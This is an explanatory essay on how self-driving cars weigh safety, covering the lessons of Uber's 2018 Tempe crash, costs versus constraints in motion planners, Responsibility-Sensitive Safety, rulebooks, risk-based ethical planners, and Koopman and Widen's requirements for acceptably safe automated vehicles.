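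In autumn 2017 Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber thought a new tablet was simple enough for the driver to take over this task. The change let the company run more test cars. A second operator would also have monitored the road and might have discouraged the driver from watching television. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators per car.

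The Volvo already had an automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Both systems used radar on the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to move out of its path, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

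Those results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle and found that a standard model of the same Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber had a real technical reason for disabling Volvo's system, but it did not replace all of the protection it had removed, and in some respects its own emergency braking was worse.

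Uber also had to make some tradeoffs, since any system that brakes for uncertain hazards must balance false alarms against missed hazards. Its decision not to have the car brake hard when a collision was unavoidable is a clearer example of a badly weighted tradeoff. The design gave no weight to the difference between a severe impact and a milder one, so it ignored the benefit of braking hard even when that could not prevent the crash.

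The missing safeguards were at least as important. Uber could justify a cautious braking rule if an alert operator was ready to intervene, and it could more easily justify a single operator if the Volvo system was also active. But each choice relied on protection that Uber had weakened elsewhere. When a pedestrian crossed where the software did not expect one, safety depended almost entirely on one person's attention, which is the kind of dependence that the aviation rule on single faults is meant to prevent. Uber's automated driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing, so it was less likely that anyone would consider the choices together.

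Uber changed much of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two operators in each car, monitored their attention and created a safety department. It limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its engineers moved their radar to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would control the brakes, so Uber's and Volvo's systems could run at once. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay even if braking could only soften a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. In its simulation of the Tempe crash with the new software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time, although by then the engineers knew which situation the software had to handle.

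## Costs and constraints in the software that steers a car

Uber's braking limits were settings in a motion planner, the part of an automated vehicle's software that determines the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. The engineers who write a planner have to decide which considerations can be traded off against one another and which are limits. They express these decisions in mathematics, so the consequences are easier to work out than in most of the earlier cases.

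### How a planner picks a path

Many planners work in a loop. The software predicts where other road users will go, generates many candidate paths, and discards any that break a constraint, such as a limit on how tightly the car can turn. It calculates a cost for each remaining path and steers along the one with the lowest cost. It repeats the process a fraction of a second later with new sensor readings, so the car follows only the beginning of most plans. Other planners calculate the best steering and braking commands directly instead of comparing candidates, but they also minimise a cost subject to constraints.

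Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple cost for a car that should follow a desired path without jerky steering:

*J* = *C*₁ Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C*₂ Σ |*δ*(*j* + 1) − *δ*(*j*)|

Here *e*(*i*) is the car's distance from the desired path at moment *i*, *δ*(*j*) is the steering angle at moment *j*, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are weights. Raising *C*₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path. A weighted sum suits this problem much better than it suits some other requirements, because a little more drift can be worth a smoother ride.

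### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose a car is following a cyclist on a narrow road and must leave at least 1.5 m when it passes. There is room to pass at 0.8 m now, which would save 20 seconds compared with waiting for the road to widen. An engineer sets the cost of each option as

cost = seconds lost + *w* × metres short,

where *w* is the penalty weight. Waiting costs 20. Passing now is 0.7 m short, so it costs 0.7*w*. The car passes too close whenever 0.7*w* is less than 20, which means whenever *w* is below about 28.6.

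The engineer might choose *w* = 100 to be safe. The car then waits behind the cyclist for up to 70 seconds, but squeezes past if the delay is any longer. Tests on roads where the longest wait is a minute would not reveal this, because the car would always wait. To make the car wait five minutes, *w* would have to be at least 429. With any fixed weight, the car squeezes past once the delay exceeds 0.7*w* seconds, even though the cyclist is in just as much danger.

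With a constraint, the planner minimises delay while keeping a gap of at least 1.5 m, however long the car has to wait. This can seem excessive when the road ahead is empty and only a painted line keeps the car from moving over. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses a similar test case, a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, and scores each path by how well it fits the reasons of the people involved. Unlike squeezing past, crossing the line gives the cyclist more room, so an engineer can make the 1.5 m gap a constraint and still let the planner weigh crossing the line against the delay.

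### When a large penalty works like a constraint

A penalty gives the same result as a constraint if there is a limit to what the car can gain by breaking the rule. If no wait on the car's route is longer than 300 seconds and every illegal pass is at least 0.7 m short, any *w* above 429 is enough. The engineer needs both limits to choose *w*, because a smaller shortfall requires a larger *w*. If the available gap were 1.49 m, the car would be a centimetre short, and *w* would have to exceed 2,000 to stop it from passing to save 20 seconds. If the gap were a millimetre short, *w* would have to exceed 20,000.

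It may not matter if a car is a millimetre too close. If it does, the engineer can add a fixed penalty for any violation, however small. On a route where no wait is longer than 300 seconds, a penalty of more than 300 seconds is enough.

The answer also depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the road widens gradually, so the car can pass sooner by leaving a smaller gap, and each metre short of 1.5 m saves 10 seconds. If the penalty is *w* × metres short, with *w* above 10, the penalty for any shortfall exceeds the time saved, so the car leaves the full 1.5 m. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. Engineers often square the shortfall instead, because smooth functions are easier to optimise. The best shortfall *s* then minimises *ws*² − 10*s*, which gives *s* = 5/*w*. With *w* = 100, the car passes 5 cm too close. A larger weight reduces this shortfall, but no finite weight eliminates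 it.

A short planning horizon can make a small weight look sufficient. A planner that looks only ten seconds ahead and ignores later delays counts at most ten seconds of delay, so a weight of 15 is enough to keep it from passing the cyclist at 0.8 m. If another engineer later extends the horizon to a minute to make the driving smoother, the same weight no longer prevents that pass.

Gerdes and Thornton warn that when the weights make some costs orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. With *w* at one million, a one-centimetre error in the measured gap counts the same as nearly three hours of delay, so the car might brake or swerve in response to sensor noise. Constraints have a milder version of this problem, because noise can move a path back and forth across the limit.

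The computer scientist Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn objects to weighted costs more generally. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, she argues that no single weight can express that safety comes first. Her claim is too strong when the gain from breaking a safety rule has a known limit, but engineers rarely know the longest delay a car will face. She also points out that combining every goal into one number makes it hard to tell why the machine acted as it did.

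### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton, engineers at Stanford, connect the choice between costs and constraints to moral philosophy. Minimising a cost resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, while a constraint resembles a deontological rule. They argue that a planner needs both.

A planner could in principle use costs for everything, by estimating the injuries each path might cause and minimising the total. Gerdes and Thornton see several problems with this. The car might sacrifice its own passengers to reduce total harm, which its buyers would dislike. If it counted only harm to passengers, it would do little to protect pedestrians, because hitting one rarely injures anyone in the car. They also repeat an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car hits a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the first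 is more likely to survive. Cars programmed this way would penalise people for protecting themselves. Sensors also cannot reliably supply the details that such a calculation needs.

They therefore propose a constraint against collisions, which a car can apply without predicting injuries. The car would have a duty not to start a collision, so it would never have to drive into danger to prevent an accident between other people. Like Nozick's side constraints, this duty covers only the car's own acts. But almost every path carries some chance of a collision, so someone still has to set a limit on that chance.

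Gerdes and Thornton would treat most traffic laws as costs, because human drivers do. People cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van, and they get annoyed with anyone who drives at exactly the speed limit in the fast lane. In a simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. When crossing the centre line in a passing zone has a low cost instead, the car goes round on the left, and a separate constraint prevents it from hitting oncoming vehicles. Where the driver can't see far enough ahead to pass on the left, the car can use the shoulder.

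Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such choices by running a real automated vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. She found that the vehicle's behaviour depended on how she coded each objective. Her thesis also uses virtue ethics, the study of good character, to help set the weights. In their earlier chapter, she and Gerdes suggest that an automated taxi might give more weight to passengers' comfort, and that an ambulance might leave a wider margin around pedestrians.

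However, treating all traffic laws alike is risky. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line and must stop for a school bus, but the school bus rule directly protects children who may be crossing the road. If an engineer gives every traffic law a cost, a long enough delay justifies breaking any of them, as in the problem of the cyclist.

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) notes that in most ordinary situations a car can satisfy expectations about mobility, safety and the traffic code without conflict. Gerdes says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that manufacturers have generally refused to program cars to decide whose life is worth more. Some have instead looked for rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them.

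### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one such set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They doubted that test driving alone could show that a car was safe enough. They thought the public would expect no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. By their estimate, showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

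Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash. No car can guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. Under the five rules of RSS, the car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

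The rule against hitting anyone from behind requires a safe following distance. The worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it might, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only as hard as it can be relied on to do. Let *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 be the speeds of the rear and front cars and *ρ* the response time. Let *a* be the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* its minimum braking afterwards, and *B* the front car's maximum braking. The rear car must have room to stop before it reaches the place where the front car stops, so the required gap is

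*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*𝒻²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. The table works it out for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel at 20 m/s before it responds | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
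| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 21²/(2 × 4) | 55.125 |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20²/(2 × 8) | −25 |
| Required gap | | 40.375 |

The gap of about 40.4 m is two seconds of travel, close to what many driving instructors recommend. The calculation compares only the cars' final positions, which is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped.

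If the gap becomes too short, for instance because another car cuts in, the rear car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this procedure never hits the one in front. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

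The rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also cannot contradict one another when several cars are nearby. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on how much the automated car may accelerate, and the automated car obeys the lowest one. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

RSS makes the gap a constraint, but choosing the numbers in the formula still involves a tradeoff. If the rear car could reliably brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap would fall to 22 m. A one-second response time would instead raise it to 56.5 m. If the front car might stop instantly, the gap would be 65.4 m, and in dense traffic another driver would soon fill it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that with more cautious numbers the guarantee holds in more situations, but the car drives more defensively,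 until normal traffic becomes impossible. They want regulators to choose the values.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof depends on what other drivers do. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula assumed a maximum of 8. It stops in 20 m instead of 25, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. If the rear car had held its speed during the half-second response instead of accelerating, it would have stopped about 40 cm short. A pessimistic assumption about one quantity can therefore make up for an optimistic one about another, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

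*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check that cars obeying RSS do not collide along their direction of travel. The researchers turned the verified model into code in a way that preserved the proof, and compared the model's predictions with simulated cars. This gives good reason to trust the mathematics, but a proof cannot show that real drivers will brake within the assumed limits, so the comparison with simulation was also useful.

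The same applies to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software predicted that a cyclist would keep to a lane. An engineer could have proved that the car would never hit a cyclist who did so, but the proof would not have protected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road.

The formula also needs accurate measurements. If the sensors read the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is 20, the calculated gap is about 35 m, more than five metres too short. If they miss the front car, the software doesn't apply the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect every object. They calculate that engineers could then check the sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. As with an aircraft's two valves, this works only if the subsystems fail independently.

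Koopman and colleagues found that a widely used computer vision system could miss people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests through long stretches of video with slight visual noise, although a human viewer could see them plainly. Such a mistake would be hard to foresee, and two camera systems trained on similar pictures might both make it. RSS also assumes that the car's computers and brakes work. Its creators present it as a test of whether the car makes safe decisions when its equipment works, and other standards cover equipment failures.

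### When no path meets every constraint

Even a car with perfect sensors can reach a point where every path breaks a constraint. A planner with only hard constraints then cannot find an allowed path, but the car is still moving. Engineers commonly add a slack variable, which measures how far a path falls short of the constraint. For the cyclist, the constraint becomes gap + *s* ≥ 1.5 m, where *s* cannot be negative, and the planner adds *w* × *s* to the cost. A path now always exists, because *s* can be as large as necessary.

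Gerdes and Thornton describe this as a constraint that normally holds and becomes a very high cost only when the problem is infeasible. That is correct only if the weight *w* is high enough. In the cyclist example, the slack variable produces exactly the original cost, which is seconds lost plus *w* times metres short. With *w* = 20, the car would squeeze past even though it could have waited.

In a safer method, the planner first finds the smallest shortfall any path can achieve, then picks the quickest path with that shortfall. Since waiting gives a shortfall of zero, the car waits behind the cyclist for as long as necessary. If a fallen tree leaves no path with a full 1.5 m, the car leaves as much room as it can. The method uses lexical priority only after feasibility has failed, but the planner has to solve two problems instead of one in little time.

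Gerdes and Thornton also suggest an order for constraints that conflict. A car should avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then other objects. They would enforce this order with slack weights, which can give a different result from a strict ranking. Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian at 1 m/s or another vehicle at 15 m/s, and the weights per m/s of impact speed are 1,000 for pedestrians and 100 for vehicles. The penalty is 1,000 for hitting the pedestrian and 1,500 for hitting the vehicle, so the car would hit the pedestrian. Under a strict ranking, it would hit the other vehicle.

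The weighted answer seems better here, if the estimates of impact speed are reliable. Gerdes and Thornton concede that their order may sometimes cause a worse result overall, such as serious property damage to avoid a minor injury. They think society might accept this in return for cars that clearly put human life first.

It is usually better to avoid the conflict. Kuipers remarks in the discussion with Koopman that learner drivers are taught to slow down on a narrow street in case someone steps out, rather than to choose whom to hit. Suppose parked cars could hide a pedestrian until the car is 12 m away. The car takes half a second to respond, then brakes at 6 m/s². From 14 m/s (50 km/h) it needs 23.3 m to stop, so it would reach the pedestrian at nearly 12 m/s unless it could swerve. From 9 m/s (32 km/h) it needs only 11.25 m. Slowing down before anyone appears therefore keeps a feasible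 path available. An engineer can add another constraint to the planner, requiring that the car always be able to stop within the distance it can see is clear.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues drop the idea of infeasibility altogether. They developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, which was building automated cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. The car always has a best available option, even when every option is terrible.

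How engineers measure a violation affects whether the planner limits its severity. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could score a car 0 if it stays below the limit and 1 if it ever exceeds it. But once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down does not improve its score. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car spends above the limit, or to multiply that time by the greatest excess speed. For collisions, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Unlike Uber's planner, one that minimised this energy would have braked hard for Elaine Herzberg even after a collision became unavoidable.

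A rulebook ranks rules by priority, but some can share a rank and others can remain unranked. In one example, a car that comes to an obstacle has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked? | Leaves its lane? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| *b* | no | no | yes | longer than *a* |
| *c* | no | yes | no | longer than *b* |
| *d* | no | yes | no | longest |

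Avoiding a blocked path has the highest priority and keeping the path short has the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle fall in between, but neither is ranked above the other. Path *a* therefore ranks below all the others, and *c* ranks above *d* because it is shorter, but the order of *b* and *c* is undecided. The car takes *b* and squeezes past the obstacle if staying in the lane has priority over clearance, and takes *c* and crosses the line if clearance has priority. This choice would matter a great deal if the obstacle were a slow cyclist.

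A legislature could set part of the order of priority among rules and let manufacturers complete it. Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can add to a rulebook in three ways without reversing any of its existing strict preferences: rank two rules that had no order between them, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom. They can merge rules with a weighted sum, which still allows tradeoffs among rules of equal rank. Slutsky gives the example of a law that puts avoiding harm to people and property first but lets each company decide whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb.

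In a strict (lexical) ranking, a lower rule matters only when options tie on every higher rule. If the top rule were to minimise the expected energy transferred to human bodies, paths would rarely tie, so the lower rules would almost never count. The safest option would often be not to drive. Engineers can avoid both problems by treating any risk below a chosen threshold as zero.

Rulebooks can also rank the wrong thing first. In another example, a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the opposite lane. Censi and colleagues rank collisions for which the car is at fault as worse than collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. They say this captures the idea behind RSS. The result is sensible here, but the ranking puts blame ahead of harm, so a car that applied it strictly would choose a fatal crash caused by someone else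 over a scratch that was its own fault.

They also recommend learning some thresholds from data, including the minimum distance from an obstacle, so that cars fit in with local driving habits. They argue that this cannot compromise safety, because the rules that protect safety still rank highest. But a cyclist's safety depends on the passing distance. If local drivers usually pass at 0.8 m, a car that learns the threshold from them will do the same and count as fully compliant.

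Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli published a paper on rulebooks in February 2026, with algorithms for planning under complicated orders of priority. In Iowa State University's announcement, Wongpiromsarn says the algorithms outperformed standard planners in situations where standard methods fail, but the announcement gives no figures and does not describe the tests. She also criticises systems that divide goals into hard and soft constraints, because they do not specify what to do when a hard constraint cannot be met. That criticism holds for a planner with no provision for such a failure, but slack variables already provide one.

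A clearer advantage of a ranking is that investigators can check after a crash whether the car followed the stated order, without having to work out what a set of weights implied at that moment. Widen, the lawyer in the discussion with Koopman, makes the related point that a company can describe a rule to buyers more accurately than it can describe behaviour the software has learned.

### Weighted risks under a cap

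Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a weighted sum with a limit on risk. Their planner generates many paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. They based the harm estimates on American crash records and left out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

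The harm estimate depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's speed. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 12 m/s hits a cyclist moving in the same direction at 5 m/s, with a combined weight of 90 kg for the cyclist and bicycle. By the planner's formula, the cyclist's speed changes by 6.6 m/s and the car's by only 0.4 m/s. A planner that considered only the people in the car would therefore have little reason to leave the cyclist more room. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that planners have neglected such differences, and proposes one that can switch between minimising the risk to the automated vehicle and the risk to other road users.

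Geisslinger and colleagues sort the paths into four levels of validity, and the planner may choose only from the highest level that contains any path. One condition for the top level is that a path's risk does not exceed a maximum acceptable level. In their illustration, a car stays behind some cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the maximum and waiting would not. The planner never weighs the length of the wait against a risk above the maximum. Below the maximum, it minimises a total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. When no path reaches the top level of validity, it drops comfort and travel time and minimises only the risk cost.

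The risk cost combines four principles. The first reduces the average risk to everyone. The second, an equality principle, reduces the differences between people's risks. The third, drawn from Rawls, reduces the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. The fourth gives somewhat less weight to the risks of people who create danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, but never reduces that weight to zero.

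The equality principle can have the perverse effect of raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 1 in a million and a cyclist a risk of 5 in a million, while another gives each of them 5 in a million. The first path has an average risk of 3 in a million and a difference of 4 between the two people. The second has an average of 5 and no difference. If the planner gives both principles equal weight and the other two make no difference, the paths' costs are 7 and 5, so it picks the second. With two road users, levelling down can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk.

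Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with one that minimised only the automated car's own risk and one that ignored risk. They used 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

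Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner produced much lower risks than the selfish planner for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and only slightly higher risks for the car itself. But in the crashes that occurred in the simulation, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under both planners. They attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in their estimates of risk. The test shows that the planner redistributes the risks it calculates, but gives little evidence that it would prevent injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

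They propose no value for the maximum acceptable risk, and they leave the weights to public agreement, perhaps with different settings in different countries. Like other caps on single acts, the maximum would not limit the total risk from many manoeuvres.

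## Koopman and Widen's requirements for an acceptably safe automated vehicle

Geisslinger's planner limits the risk of a single manoeuvre. A separate question is whether a vehicle that makes millions of manoeuvres should be on the road, which developers usually answer by comparing its crash record with that of human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this comparison is necessary but not enough. The "net risk" in their title is the expected harm summed over everyone affected. They want a vehicle to meet six requirements at once, so that a good result on one does not excuse a failure on another.

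### Safety as a set of constraints

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, engineers list the hazards and reduce the risk of each until it seems reasonable. This approach relied on a human driver to obey the law, make way for fire engines and stop when conditions became too difficult. When a vehicle has no human driver, its designers have to provide for all of these tasks.

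In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen propose new definitions, under which a system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case", which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Safety constraints are the limits that stakeholders' requirements impose. They can apply to net risk, a single risk or a pattern of harm, or they can require a type of behaviour. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of how likely its software estimates a collision to be.

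In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman said that once developers have met every constraint, they may optimise whatever they like, including profit. He connects this with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough on every point instead of searching for the best one. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he uses air and water as his illustration.

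The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson had already described safety as enforcing constraints. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she separates a system's goals from the limits on how it may achieve them. Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns airline pilots of possible mid-air collisions. TCAS must not interfere with air traffic control on the ground, but this cannot be one of its goals, because the surest way to avoid interfering would be not to build it. Similarly, a robotaxi could avoid running red lights by never leaving its garage.

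Leveson accepts some uses of weighted scores. When her colleagues had to compare hundreds of designs for missions to the Moon and Mars, they took a weighted average of each hazard's severity and the difficulty of controlling it. She considers this far from ideal but useful for producing a shortlist, which engineers could then examine more carefully.

### The human driver as a baseline

The first requirement on Koopman and Widen's list is positive risk balance, which means that automated driving must cause no more harm overall than human driving. The idea comes from *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a set of twenty rules by a commission appointed by the German transport minister. Under its second rule, licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The third rule permits the risks that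 technology cannot remove if the balance is positive.

The second rule states a necessary condition, but people often treat it as sufficient. According to iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, a key finding of the German report is that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry tends to focus on the risk balance, although the commission also set prohibitions.

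Even this one requirement needs a comparison with human drivers on the same roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, a toll motorway. Suppose human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles across all roads and 0.4 on the safest ones. An automated fleet that uses only the safest roads and has 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles would have half the death rate of human drivers overall, but a rate 50% higher than that of human drivers on the same roads.

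A car's safety features can also distort the comparison. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than the average car only because every vehicle in it has automatic emergency braking. Suppose that over some distance average cars have 100 crashes, while new cars with this braking have 80 when people drive them and 90 when the computer does. The computer-driven fleet has fewer crashes than average, even though the computer crashes more often than people do in the same cars. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who estimated that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

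Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, also considers it necessary for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as human-driven ones, and asks which human-driven vehicles they should be compared with. Of the human errors behind American crashes, about a third involve intoxication, 30% speeding and 20% distraction. Alcohol locks, speed limiters and attention monitors could prevent many of these errors. If governments required such devices, automated vehicles would have to match the safety of much safer human drivers.

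Nobody can establish a positive risk balance for deaths before launch. Koopman and Widen use an American rate of one death per 74 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death. Demonstrating a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take 11 billion miles, according to a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that Lundgren cites. Developers also keep changing the software, so the miles they have recorded may not reflect how the current version drives. If every car in the fleet runs the same program, one faulty update could cause many severe crashes in a short time.

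Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner, but how well they predict deaths is uncertain. This uncertainty is a practical argument for Koopman and Widen's other requirements, because an inspector can check before launch whether a car stops at red lights or whether its makers followed a recognised engineering standard.

### Pedestrians who pay for passengers' safety

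Risk transfer means lowering total harm while raising the harm to one group. Goodall gives the example of automated vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. He suggests that this might be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall.

A weighted sum can partly reflect concern for pedestrians by counting each pedestrian death as *w* occupant deaths. A vehicle that kills 100 more pedestrians but saves 1,000 occupants is then acceptable whenever *w* is below 10. With *w* at 12, regulators would reject that vehicle but accept one that killed 100 more pedestrians and saved 1,300 occupants. Koopman objects that any such weighting lets one group's safety outweigh another's. A constraint against additional pedestrian deaths would rule out both vehicles.

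Koopman and Widen imagine that total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, and in 2022 it had 7,522 pedestrian deaths. On those figures, pedestrians would account for about 15,000 of 20,000 deaths, or 75% instead of 19%. In another example, Koopman imagines that affluent people ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk triples for pedestrians who cannot afford the ride. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40%.

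Some of their other cases are more extreme. In one, deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated vehicle rolled through a stop sign. In Koopman's later version, American deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on marked crossings near schools, killed by speeding cars that have just run a red light.

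These cases combine several objections. The victims are children, the cars break the law, and the crashes share an obvious cause that engineers could probably fix. Someone who cares only about total deaths would also want the fault fixed, since that could save another 10,000 lives a year. The two views differ only on what to do until then. Keeping the cars on the road saves 30,000 lives a year, or about 82 a day, compared with going back to human drivers. Goodall's example is a better test because it involves no lawbreaking and no fault to fix, only a different distribution of deaths.

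The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by independent experts, also opposes risk transfer. Koopman and Widen note its recommendation that no category of road user face more risk than before. They add that testing immature vehicles transfers risk from future road users to present ones, who may be hurt so that later vehicles can be safer.

A car can also be programmed to transfer risk in a single crash. The German commission's ninth rule prohibits both choosing victims by age, sex or other personal features and offsetting one victim against another. It also protects people who played no part in creating the danger. However, the commission says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, so its position is not entirely clear.

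Koopman and Widen suggest a constraint for such crashes. Once a car's software determines that the car is likely to hurt someone, the car may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. A car heading for a tree could not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. Koopman and Widen concede that this might not minimise harm, but they defend using the constraint until people agree on something better, because it is easy to define and consistent with the German rules.

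### Careless driving, standards and fairness

A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend himself by pointing to forty years of careful driving. Koopman and Widen want the same rule to apply to computer drivers. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". In their example, a car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its passenger is asleep in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for sleeping. They would hold the manufacturer responsible for what would be negligence in a human driver.

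Koopman and Widen do not think avoiding blame is enough. Suppose other cars hit robotaxis from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake unexpectedly, but the other driver is always legally at fault. Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all the crashes it is in. They also expect the computer to drive defensively, for instance by waiting at a green light if a car on the cross street does not seem to be slowing down.

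The next requirement is conformance to the industry's own safety standards. Koopman and Widen reject companies' frequent objection that standards stifle innovation, because the relevant ones require engineers to analyse and reduce hazards without prescribing any particular technology. A company can follow a careful process and still build a dangerous car, so conformance is better understood as evidence of safety than as safety itself. It matters most before launch, when there is little other evidence.

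A fifth requirement covers particular dangerous behaviours. American regulators recall vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk, usually after finding a specific defect, and seldom consider a model's overall death rate. British regulators ask whether the operator has made each risk as low as reasonably practicable. Either approach would let the regulator act against a car that ignores stop signs, even if its overall safety record were excellent.

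Koopman shows that the reverse can also happen. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, regulators might find no defect to recall, but the roads could be more dangerous than they are now. A vehicle can therefore pass either the test for unreasonable risks or the test for overall risk and fail the other, which is a good reason to keep both.

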